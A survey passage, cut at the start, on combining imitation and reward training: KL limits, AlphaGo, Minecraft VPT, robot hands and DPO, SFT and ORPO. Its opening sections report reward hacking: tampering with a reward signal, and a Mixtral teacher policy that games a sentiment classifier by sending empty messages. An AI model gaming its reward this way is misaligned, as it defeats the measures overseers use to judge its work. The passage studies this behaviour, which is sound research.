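More demonstrations barely help. They use up some simple events, so the next surprise takes slightly longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The conclusion is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is bad, for example because a system could get it by tampering with its own reward signal, and the system is clever enough to discover this. KL still has an advantage over some alternatives, because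 a finite KL limit rules out any action that is impossible for the imitator. Under a limit on total variation distance, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the imitator is perfect.

### A teacher who says nothing

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. One copy of the model played a student, and they used reinforcement learning to train another policy that played the teacher. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

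They first tried an ordinary penalty per token but found no coefficient that worked. Once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a coefficient large enough to prevent this also stopped the policy from learning. They therefore built a network whose divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. They ran three experiments with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

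With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then gave empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty messages, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing to send them added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher sent empty messages less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

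Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same limit on total divergence didn't weaken the effect. Silence was about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with a limit of 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a response. Even 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 1,000-token answer.

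They connect the experiment with their theory by noting that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing when a student speaks. If they are right, the 10-nat policy is more than 10 nats from human behaviour, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the training data, which may include many broken transcripts. If the real rate of such silence were high enough, a crude reward could also produce it within a 10-nat limit around a perfect imitator. The experiment clearly shows that a policy can make one lasting change in behaviour within a small KL limit, but it is weaker evidence that imitation errors made the change possible.

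### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy. Their imitator keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses about the operator give "grip" probabilities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and "throw" probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. The imitator gives "grip" 0.80 and "throw" 0. Any leftover probability becomes the chance that it asks a person what to do.

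If the true description of the person is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy $\pi$ therefore diverges from the cautious imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so an upper limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the person. Ordinary imitation doesn't guarantee this. With suitable settings, the true description stays in the set with high probability.

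The drawback is that the system must sometimes stop and ask. In theory, it asks less and less often, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The decline can still be slow. For instance, a probability of $t^{-0.4}$ at step $t$ satisfies the condition and is still 6% at step 1,000.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model. An ensemble of networks could approximate the set of hypotheses, but the guarantee fails if all the networks share a blind spot. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also accept that a policy tied closely to human behaviour may perform worse than a less constrained system could.

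### Coefficients in practice

In *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the Korean company NAVER Cloud reports using a penalty in RLHF but not in RLVR. The team removed it from RLVR because early experiments suggested that it restricted exploration. They then no longer had to run a second model to compute the reference probabilities. In RLHF, they penalized movement away from the SFT checkpoint with a coefficient of 0.1, giving up some exploration for stability.

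The table compares these choices with the experiments on forgetting. Its last column gives $e^{1/\beta}$, the factor by which the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a response over one that scores one point lower.

| Run | Source of reward | Reference policy | $\beta$ | Factor per point of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, RLVR | Mainly programs | None | 0 | No limit |
| *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, RLHF | Reward model | SFT checkpoint | 0.1 | 22,000 |
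| Shenfeld and colleagues | Check for success | None | 0 | No limit |
| Chen, Razin and colleagues | Check for correctness | Released instruct model | 0.05 | 485 million |

The NAVER team call a $\beta$ of 0.1 relatively strong, but its strength depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. On the raw Bradley-Terry scale, a one-point difference in reward corresponds to only a 73% preference, yet at the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ it would multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 22,000.

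There is a reasonable case for keeping the policy closer to its starting point when the reward comes from a learned model than when it comes from a program that checks answers. A reward model becomes less reliable as responses grow less like those that people compared, so high scores far from the starting point may be wrong. A program that checks a sum works equally well on unfamiliar solutions, and a policy that rarely succeeds may have to change a lot to improve. The argument is weaker when the program checks only part of what matters, as when code passes a test suite with too few tests.

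The choice of reference can matter as much as the coefficient. When the NAVER team ran RLHF after RLVR, the model lost some of the reasoning ability it had gained. Their penalty pulled it towards the SFT checkpoint, which predates those gains, so the penalty may have contributed to the decline. They fixed the problem by mixing both kinds of task in every batch, so the model kept training on checkable problems while it learned from the reward model.

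## Results in games and robot control

Nearly all the language-model experiments described so far began from a pretrained network, so they can't show what reward training would achieve without imitation. In a game or a simulator, researchers can start one policy from random weights and another from imitation-trained weights, then give both the same reward. The outcomes differ greatly between tasks. In Go, a program trained without human games became the strongest player, while in Minecraft a policy without imitation never reliably learned to collect wood.

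### Go with human games

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized Go board. To build it, Silver, Huang and colleagues (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016) first trained a 13-layer network to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On new positions, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network from another group.

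They then copied the weights into a second network and trained it with the policy gradient. The reward was +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing, with none for individual moves. The network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself so that it wouldn't learn to beat only its current self. After training, it won more than 80% of its games against the imitator, which by Silver and colleagues' conversion is an improvement of about one amateur rank. With no lookahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

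This experiment measures the effect of adding reinforcement learning after imitation. It includes no network that learned by self-play from random weights, so it can't show how much starting with imitation helped.

In matches AlphaGo also looked ahead, and here the imitator turned out to be more useful than the stronger network. The program simulates many continuations from the current position. At each position $s$ in a simulation, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

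$$Q(s,a)+c\,\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, $N$ is the number of those simulations, and $P$ is the probability that a policy network gives the move. The factor $c$ is the same for every move in the position.

AlphaGo played better when $P$ came from the imitator than when it came from the reward-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider several promising moves, whereas reward training concentrates on a single best one. Suppose the favourite move has $P=0.30$ and the imitator gives an alternative $P=0.01$. After 29 simulations of the favourite and none of the alternative, the second term is the same for both moves. If reward training had cut the alternative to 0.0001, the two terms would become equal only after 2,999 simulations. Reward training can therefore make a policy better at choosing one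 move but worse at proposing moves for a search to check. Models that suited single attempts differed in the same way from those that suited best-of-N sampling.

The reward-trained network still contributed by generating training games for the *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position. When the value network trained on complete human games, it memorised their results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues therefore had the reward-trained network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each, which changed the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. Self-play by the imitation-trained network produced a less useful value network. The final program used the imitation-trained network to propose moves and relied on the value network for much of its judgement of positions.

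### Go without human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), replaced the human games with self-play from random weights. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, has a single network that outputs move probabilities $p$ and a prediction $v$ of the result. Before each move in a training game, it runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network. The share of simulations that try each move gives a second set of probabilities, $q$. These usually favour stronger moves than $p$ does, because the search has looked ahead. Once the game has a result $z$, training lowers

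$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term is the cloning loss, with the search as the demonstrator. If the network gives a move 5% and the search spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it, the network trains towards 50%. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learns by imitation, but it imitates an improved version of itself.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Leaving out human games can't be the only reason for that score, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of games, two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, finished 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so the two changes could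 account for most of the gap.

Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the human games. The first compares imitation alone with reward training alone. A network of the same design, trained only to predict human moves, was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. The second comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which started by imitating human games and then trained with the same self-play algorithm. AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, beat it by 89 games to 11.

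Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions, so the match doesn't show that human games limited its play. They may have, because AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later favored previously unknown variations that a policy tied closely to human play might have missed. Still, the results mainly show that human games weren't necessary.

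Several properties of Go made this possible. The program had the exact rules, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves and score a finished game correctly. Self-play also solved the problem of never receiving a reward. A random player would almost never beat a champion, but it wins about half its games against another random player. As it improves, its opponent improves too, so it continues to win some games and lose others.

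AlphaGo Zero also needed a new source of variety, so at the start of each search it mixed 25% random noise into the network's probabilities. This let the search try any legal move, including moves the network had given almost no probability.

Finally, the games were quick to generate, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, 4.9 million games would take about 12 years in sequence, but many games can run at once. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), Pedro Domingos, who wrote a book on machine learning, pointed out that 4.9 million games was vastly more than Lee Sedol had played before becoming a champion.

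### Minecraft

In Minecraft, players gather materials and build things in an open world. The game has no evenly matched opponent to guarantee early wins, and even the first reward is hard to reach. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to play with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second. Collecting a log takes 60 "attack" actions in a row, even if the character is facing a tree. A random policy that attacks half the time would succeed with probability $2^{-60}$, or about one in $10^{18}$.

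People post many videos of their play online, but these don't record which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues paid players to record 1,962 hours of play with their key presses and mouse movements. They trained a network on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's effect. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained another network to imitate the labelled actions. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of paid recordings might have been enough to train the labelling network.

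The resulting clone could chop down trees, but it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. A second round of cloning, on videos of the start of a game, multiplied the clone's rate by 2.5.

In the reward stage, the policy had 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe in a new world, a task that usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. It earned a reward for each item along the way, such as logs, planks, stone tools, iron and diamonds. Training lasted about 1.3 million attempts, or 25 years of play.

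| Starting policy | KL penalty for leaving it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | Almost no reward |
| Clone of all the videos | Yes | Reward of about 13; makes furnaces but doesn't smelt iron |
| Clone after the second round | Yes | Reward of 25; iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Clone after the second round | None | Progress stalls after 100,000 attempts, at crafting tables |

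Human players given the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of attempts, found diamonds in 15%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best policy therefore performed at about human level until the last step, making the diamond pickaxe.

Baker and colleagues think the first clone got stuck at the furnace because it was too unlikely to smelt iron even with the right materials. A second round of cloning, on early-game videos, improved the result. They also cloned recordings of paid players building a simple house. Before reward training, that clone was the best policy, making 213 times as many crafting tables as the first clone and some stone tools. Yet in preliminary experiments, reward training did better when it started from the clone of early-game videos. One possible reason is that house-building is a narrow task that includes little of the mining needed later.

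Without the penalty, the policy probably lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe while it was still learning to chop logs and make planks, much as a robot arm can lose its placing skill before it practises placing. Shenfeld and colleagues found that language models forgot little without a penalty, but their tasks didn't require a policy to keep a skill for use much later in training.

Baker and colleagues cite AlphaStar for the penalty. AlphaStar, a program developed by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Its developers could imitate human games directly because online platforms already provided large sets of StarCraft games that included the players' actions.

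### A robot hand with 25 demonstrations

An early robotics study, *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), compared two ways of getting past a sparse reward, imitation and writing a more detailed reward. It used a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 independently moving joints. The hand had to move a ball to a target, hammer in a nail, open a latched door, or turn a pen to a given angle. Each task had 25 demonstrations. People gave the demonstrations for the first three tasks in virtual reality with a sensor glove. Those for the pen came from a policy that had already trained for a long time on a detailed reward.

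Cloning alone usually failed. A cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The demonstrations did show how to hit the nail, but this was of little use until the hand could hold the hammer properly. The researchers therefore kept the demonstrations in the second stage, in a method called *demonstration-augmented policy gradient* (DAPG). At iteration $k$ it follows

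$$\sum_{\text{own attempts}} A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\;+\sum_{\text{demonstrations}} 0.1\times 0.95^{k}\,A_{\max}\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage among the policy's own recent actions. At first, a demonstrated action counts a tenth as much as the best of these. By iteration 50 it counts less than a hundredth as much, so the demonstrations no longer hold back a policy that may have become better than they are.

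The table gives the hours of simulated robot time needed to reach a 90% success rate.

| Task | Demonstrations, reward only for success | No demonstrations, detailed reward | No demonstrations, reward only for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball | 5.8 | 98 | Never |
| Hammer a nail | 6.1 | 50 | Never |
| Open a door | 4.7 | 16 | Never |
| Turn a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

Rajeswaran and colleagues write that demonstrations made learning almost 30 times faster on the ball task, but their own figures give a speedup of 17 times on that task, 29 times on the pen task and 3.5 times on the door task. These speedups combine the effects of starting from a clone and adding the extra term, so they don't show how much each contributed.

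Demonstrations also made the hand move more like a person's and cope with more changes in the ball's size and weight. Policies trained on a detailed reward without demonstrations gripped objects strangely and coped poorly with these changes. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that human strategies for such tasks are robust in ways that are hard to express in a reward function.

These results were all in simulation, although *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later applied DAPG to physical hardware. The policies also did not necessarily work outside the conditions they trained in. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) repeated the ball task with training restricted to an area 0.3 metres wide. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time in that area, but 69% over the full 0.5-metre workspace.

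### Tuning pretrained robot policies

Many newer robot policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers typically start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate large numbers of robot demonstrations. The second stage, reinforcement learning, is difficult because many VLAs produce an action by refining random noise in several steps. Computing the policy gradient requires the probability of the chosen action, which is hard to calculate for this process. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also reports that PPO and similar methods often need many attempts and can be unstable with large VLAs.

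Wagenmaker and colleagues describe four ways to run the second stage, reinforcement learning, although their own method, posterior behavioural cloning, changes the first. Developers can update the model's weights. They can keep the model fixed and train a small second policy to correct its output, for instance by moving a grip two millimetres to the left. They can steer the model's sampling, for example by training a small policy to choose the starting noise that the frozen model turns into an action. Or they can train a value function, sample several actions from the model, and carry out the one with the highest predicted value.

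The choice of method affects how far the robot can depart from its demonstrations. Choosing the noise or filtering the samples can only select actions that the model already produces, so both methods depend heavily on the range of those actions. A correction can go beyond that range, though a small one won't fix a bad plan. Updating the weights allows larger changes but is more likely to damage existing skills.

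In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a paper named after its model, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) update the weights but avoid the policy gradient. Their company, Physical Intelligence, pretrained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each target task. A two-armed robot then attempted the task, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator took over to correct mistakes, much as in DAgger.

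The reward is −1 for every step and a large negative number for a failed attempt, so fast successes score best. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose a movement takes 50 steps and the prediction falls from 300 to 220. The movement reduced the predicted time remaining by 80 steps, 30 more than it took, so its advantage is +30. If the prediction had fallen only to 280, the advantage would be −30.

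Amin and colleagues turn each advantage into a text label, "positive" or "negative", using a threshold that depends on the task. They always label operators' corrections "positive". They then train the policy to imitate all the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the trained policy controls the robot, they always set the label to "positive".

For example, suppose that in some situation the recorded attempts are 20% clean grips and 80% fumbles, and that 90% of the grips but only 10% of the fumbles are labelled positive. Clean grips then make up 69% of the positive examples, so a policy that imitates those examples accurately grips cleanly 69% of the time. If the data contained no clean grips, relabelling couldn't add any. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method explores simply, through chance variation and human corrections. They consider this reasonable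 when the imitation policy already behaves sensibly.

The next table compares the final policies with the initial policies run on the robots. The initial policies had been trained on task demonstrations and had some reward-based pretraining on recorded data, but had no training on their own attempts.

| Task | Successful completions per hour | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Up by 50% | Above 90% |
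| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | More than doubled | Below 90% |
| Making a double espresso | More than doubled | Above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | Doubled | About 90% for folding and labelling |

Failures on varied laundry and espresso also fell by about half. The T-shirt policy used two rounds of 300 attempts with no human corrections. Box assembly used two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with corrections, and its throughput fell after the first round, then rose in the second. In a stricter test, robots had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, from a position where the starting policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, they succeeded 97% of the time.

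Some of the gains were in speed rather than reliability. The success rate on T-shirts and shorts was already close to its maximum before training on the robot's own attempts, but throughput still rose. Operators' corrections can rescue a failing attempt, but Amin and colleagues note that these corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed.

Training with PPO on the same attempts barely improved the starting policy, even with very small updates to keep it stable. PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, but most of these attempts came from other policies, so the result doesn't show that PPO would fail in its usual form. The study also has no robot that learned from random weights, so, like the first AlphaGo experiment, it measures what reward training adds to imitation but not how much imitation contributes.

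### When imitation can be left out

Imitation is necessary with a sparse reward only if unskilled behaviour never earns that reward. In the hand experiments, random movements sometimes turned the pen correctly, and a policy learned that task from the sparse reward alone, though it took 322 hours. Random movements never completed the other three tasks, so a policy without demonstrations had no success to reinforce. A detailed reward can replace demonstrations, as it did for the hand, but only if it guides the policy from its first movements. The Minecraft policy could earn a reward for every item from logs onwards, but when it started from random weights, it almost never got a log.

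Even when random behaviour would eventually succeed, it may take too much time and material. At 200 seconds each, 4.9 million attempts at making espresso would take one robot about 31 years, use up coffee and break cups. People also have to reset the scene and judge the result. Simulation reduces the need for physical trials, but nobody has rules as exact as those of Go for how wet coffee grounds or a crumpled shirt behave. *Physical AI* warns that a policy may exploit errors in a learned model of the world, which inflates its estimated return, so developers still need to measure results on physical robots. A robot that starts by imitating sensible movements has fewer dangerous ones to try, though imitation doesn't make exploration safe.

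Sometimes human-like behaviour is part of the goal. AlphaGo Zero could play unlike people because the rules of Go alone define winning. A robot that works beside people may need to move in ways they can anticipate, and its reward may not measure this. Language depends even more on imitation, because the meanings of words are human conventions. Rewarding a policy only for the correct final answer to a sum doesn't teach it to explain the sum in English. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which skipped SFT before reinforcement learning, began from a base model that had learned to predict human text.

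## Preference tuning from base, supervised and instruction-tuned models

Preference tuning always follows some imitation, because a language model with random weights would write gibberish, and nobody could usefully choose between two such outputs. The earliest sensible starting point is the base model, but developers can also start later, from an SFT checkpoint or a released instruct model.

### What the starting point changes

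In the usual pipeline, one checkpoint generates the responses that people compare, provides the initial weights for both the reward model and the policy, and serves as the reference for the KL penalty. Starting from a different checkpoint can change all of these at once.

| | Base model | SFT checkpoint | Released instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to compare | Answers mixed with text that ignores the request | Answers of varying quality | Mostly competent answers, which may be hard to tell apart |
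| What the reward model has seen | Little that resembles the policy's first samples, if its data came from chat models | Usually samples from this checkpoint or a similar one | Possibly only answers from older or weaker models |
| Where exploration begins | Ordinary text, in which good answers may be rare | The demonstrators' style | Habits that earlier preference tuning may have narrowed |
| What the KL penalty protects | The habits of general text | The demonstrated style | All earlier tuning, including any the developer hasn't disclosed |

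The KL penalty can be large when preference tuning starts from a base model. Suppose the model summarises a forum post on one attempt in fifty and otherwise adds another comment to the thread. A policy that always summarises has a KL divergence from this model of at least $\log 50$, or about 3.9 nats, even if its summaries are no better. Starting from an SFT checkpoint that already summarises every time avoids this part of the penalty. It also makes better use of labellers' time, because a choice between two comments teaches us little about good summaries.

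### Early starting points

Early experiments used tasks that suited a pretrained model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained models to continue a passage with positive sentiment or physical description. A pretrained model can already continue a passage, so the reward only had to change the style, which took very little preference data. Summarisation was harder, and the models mostly learned which parts of the source to copy. Letting a policy move further from its starting point raised its reward but made its text less natural.

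In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began with SFT, training models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on people's summaries of Reddit posts. They started both the reward model and the policy from the resulting checkpoint, and penalized the policy during PPO for moving away from it. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human judges preferred the final policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the supervised baseline. The difference measures what reward training added to SFT, but not how well a policy trained without SFT would have done.

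In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the same order to general requests. Labellers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though that comparison combines the effects of SFT and reward training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes SFT, reward modelling and policy optimisation as the typical order, and notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

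Two other assistants from 2022 started instead from pretrained models with prompts. Anthropic wrote a prompt that made its model behave like a helpful assistant, then trained the model to behave the same way without the prompt. This training, called *context distillation*, is also imitation, with the prompted model as the demonstrator. DeepMind's Sparrow started from Chinchilla and a prompt that set out how a good conversation should go. These projects used different models, tasks and data, so we can't rank their starting points by comparing the results.

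### DPO and its reference model

DPO makes the role of the starting point explicit, because the reference policy appears in the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

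Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Let $y_w$ be the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, and let $d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measure how far the policy has raised a response's log-probability above the reference's. Maximising the likelihood of people's choices then means minimising

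$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d(y_w)-d(y_l))\big)\big].$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference, both values of $d$ are zero, and the predicted chance of each human choice is 50%. The updates then raise the probability of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$. Pairs the policy orders wrongly get the most weight, and pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin get almost none.

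The DPO loss depends on how the policy's probabilities change relative to the reference, not on their final values. If the reference gives the preferred response 1% and the rejected one 10%, a policy that moves them to 2% and 5% has ordered the pair correctly by DPO's measure, but it writes the rejected response more often. This seems to be common. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that, in almost half of the training pairs a DPO-trained model had ordered correctly by this measure, the model still gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability per token.

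A base-model reference can therefore keep the tuned model from often using a style that is rare in the base model. Suppose the base model works through a sum step by step once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise states only an answer. People prefer worked steps 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of worked steps by $e^{5}$, or 148, but still uses them only 13% of the time. If the reference were an SFT checkpoint that shows its steps half the time, the same preference would raise this to 99%. With the base-model reference, halving $\beta$ would raise it to 96%.

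A strong preference removes this obstacle. If people prefer a style 90% of the time and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of using that style by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, which is enough to overcome almost any starting odds. At the optimum, the reference therefore matters most when the preference for a style is weak or the comparisons don't reveal it.

Rafailov and colleagues used a fine-tuned model rather than a base model as the reference for DPO. They recommend the SFT checkpoint that produced the responses or, if it isn't available, a model first fine-tuned on the preferred responses. For Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a base model, on the preferred responses. On Reddit summaries, DPO and PPO started from the same SFT checkpoint. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the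 time, as judged by GPT-4. These results support using DPO after supervised fine-tuning, but they don't show that DPO can replace it.

### Dividing a budget

Comparisons are often cheaper to collect than demonstrations, so a developer with limited money might want to skip SFT. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested this in *Balancing the Budget* with over 1,000 training runs. They trained Llama and Qwen base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters separately on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, and solving grade-school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark).

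Raghavendra and colleagues tested budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. They gave all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of each budget to SFT and the rest to preference data for DPO. In some runs, they replaced DPO with KTO, which doesn't need paired responses, and the pattern was similar.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more examples, the best mixtures included more preference data. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT.

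When GPT-4o produced the maths data, a demonstration cost \$0.0023 and a comparison \$0.0011. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated other price ratios, from demonstrations that cost ten times as much as comparisons to ones that cost a fifth as much. Under most of these ratios, it was still better to do some initial SFT and then spend the money on comparisons. More SFT was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were relatively cheap.

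Leaving out SFT entirely hurt performance, however. When DPO started directly from the base model, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in maths. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the *cold-start problem*. Giving less than 10% of the budget to SFT raised performance by 15–20% on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K. The benefit on instruction following was more gradual.

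### What a thousand demonstrations taught

One of their maths problems shows how the training stages differed. A pair of boots costs \$5 more than two pairs of heels together, and the heels cost \$33 and twice that, so the boots cost \$104. The base Llama model answered \$200. After training on only 10,000 comparisons, it wrote numbered lines but repeated the same wrong statement. After only 1,000 demonstrations, it set out the steps neatly but subtracted the \$5 and got \$94. After 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 comparisons, it got the right answer.

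To see whether this was typical, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 responses to test problems and checked each for a correct answer, any multi-step reasoning, and the exact format the system message specified. The base model often gave only a word or phrase. After DPO alone, it attempted more reasoning but didn't learn the exact format, and its accuracy barely improved. Using 10% of the data for SFT fixed the format and substantially improved accuracy.

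The base model's responses averaged 289 characters. DPO alone increased this to 568, much of it rambling. SFT followed by DPO gave an average of 446, close to the training data's 457.

Raghavendra and colleagues think DPO kept the policy too close to a base model that seldom reasons in steps. As evidence, they report that lowering $\beta$ below 0.1 improved maths performance when DPO started from the base model. But the improvement was slight, so other features of the experiment probably contributed too.

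One possible cause is the preference data. The responses came from a Llama checkpoint that had already trained on 1,000 worked solutions, so both responses in a pair probably often used the requested format. For such a pair, we can write each response's probability as

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(\text{format}\mid x)\;\pi(y\mid x,\text{format}).$$

The first factor is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. The policy can therefore learn which worked solution is better without becoming more likely to produce one. Some pairs must have differed in format, because GPT-4o scored responses partly on format, but the data may have included few pairs of a worked solution and a bare answer.

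The demonstrations had other advantages. GPT-4o wrote them, and the researchers kept only correct solutions, whereas a much smaller model wrote the responses in the comparisons. The demonstrations used GSM8K's own training problems, while the comparisons used problems from another collection. SFT's learning rate was also ten times DPO's, which may have limited how much DPO alone could change a model's style.

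The results are good evidence that a little SFT helps in this pipeline, but they don't rule out using preferences to teach a base model to reason in steps. The base model might learn the step-by-step format from comparisons if developers collected pairs in which a worked solution was preferred to a bare answer.

### Combining SFT with preference tuning

SFT can also make bad responses more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained the small language model OPT-350M only on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data. The rejected responses became more probable too, sometimes more so than the preferred ones. Both kinds are conversational replies, so a model that learns to write one probably learns much of what it needs to write the other.

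Their method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), adds a penalty for this during SFT. Let $P(y)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to a response's tokens, and let $\text{odds}(y)=P(y)/(1-P(y))$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens. If $P$ is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, this term is 0.69. The odds ratio is 1.5, so with $\lambda=0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, the second term adds 0.05. ORPO needs no reference model or earlier SFT stage, but imitation still makes up most of the loss.

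After tuning with ORPO, Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, had a win rate of 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark uses a GPT-4 model to compare responses with those of a reference model. Phi-2 scored 0.11% after SFT alone and 0.78% after SFT followed by DPO. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored 9.44% after ORPO, compared with 4.96% for Meta's chat version.

The two-stage baselines were weak, though. When Hong and colleagues applied SFT and then DPO to Llama 2, they couldn't evaluate the outputs, which suggests that something went wrong in training. With smaller OPT models, ORPO's win rate over SFT plus DPO on the dialogue data rose from 41.7% at 125 million parameters to 70.9% at 1.3 billion. They judged those comparisons with a reward model trained on the same preference data set.

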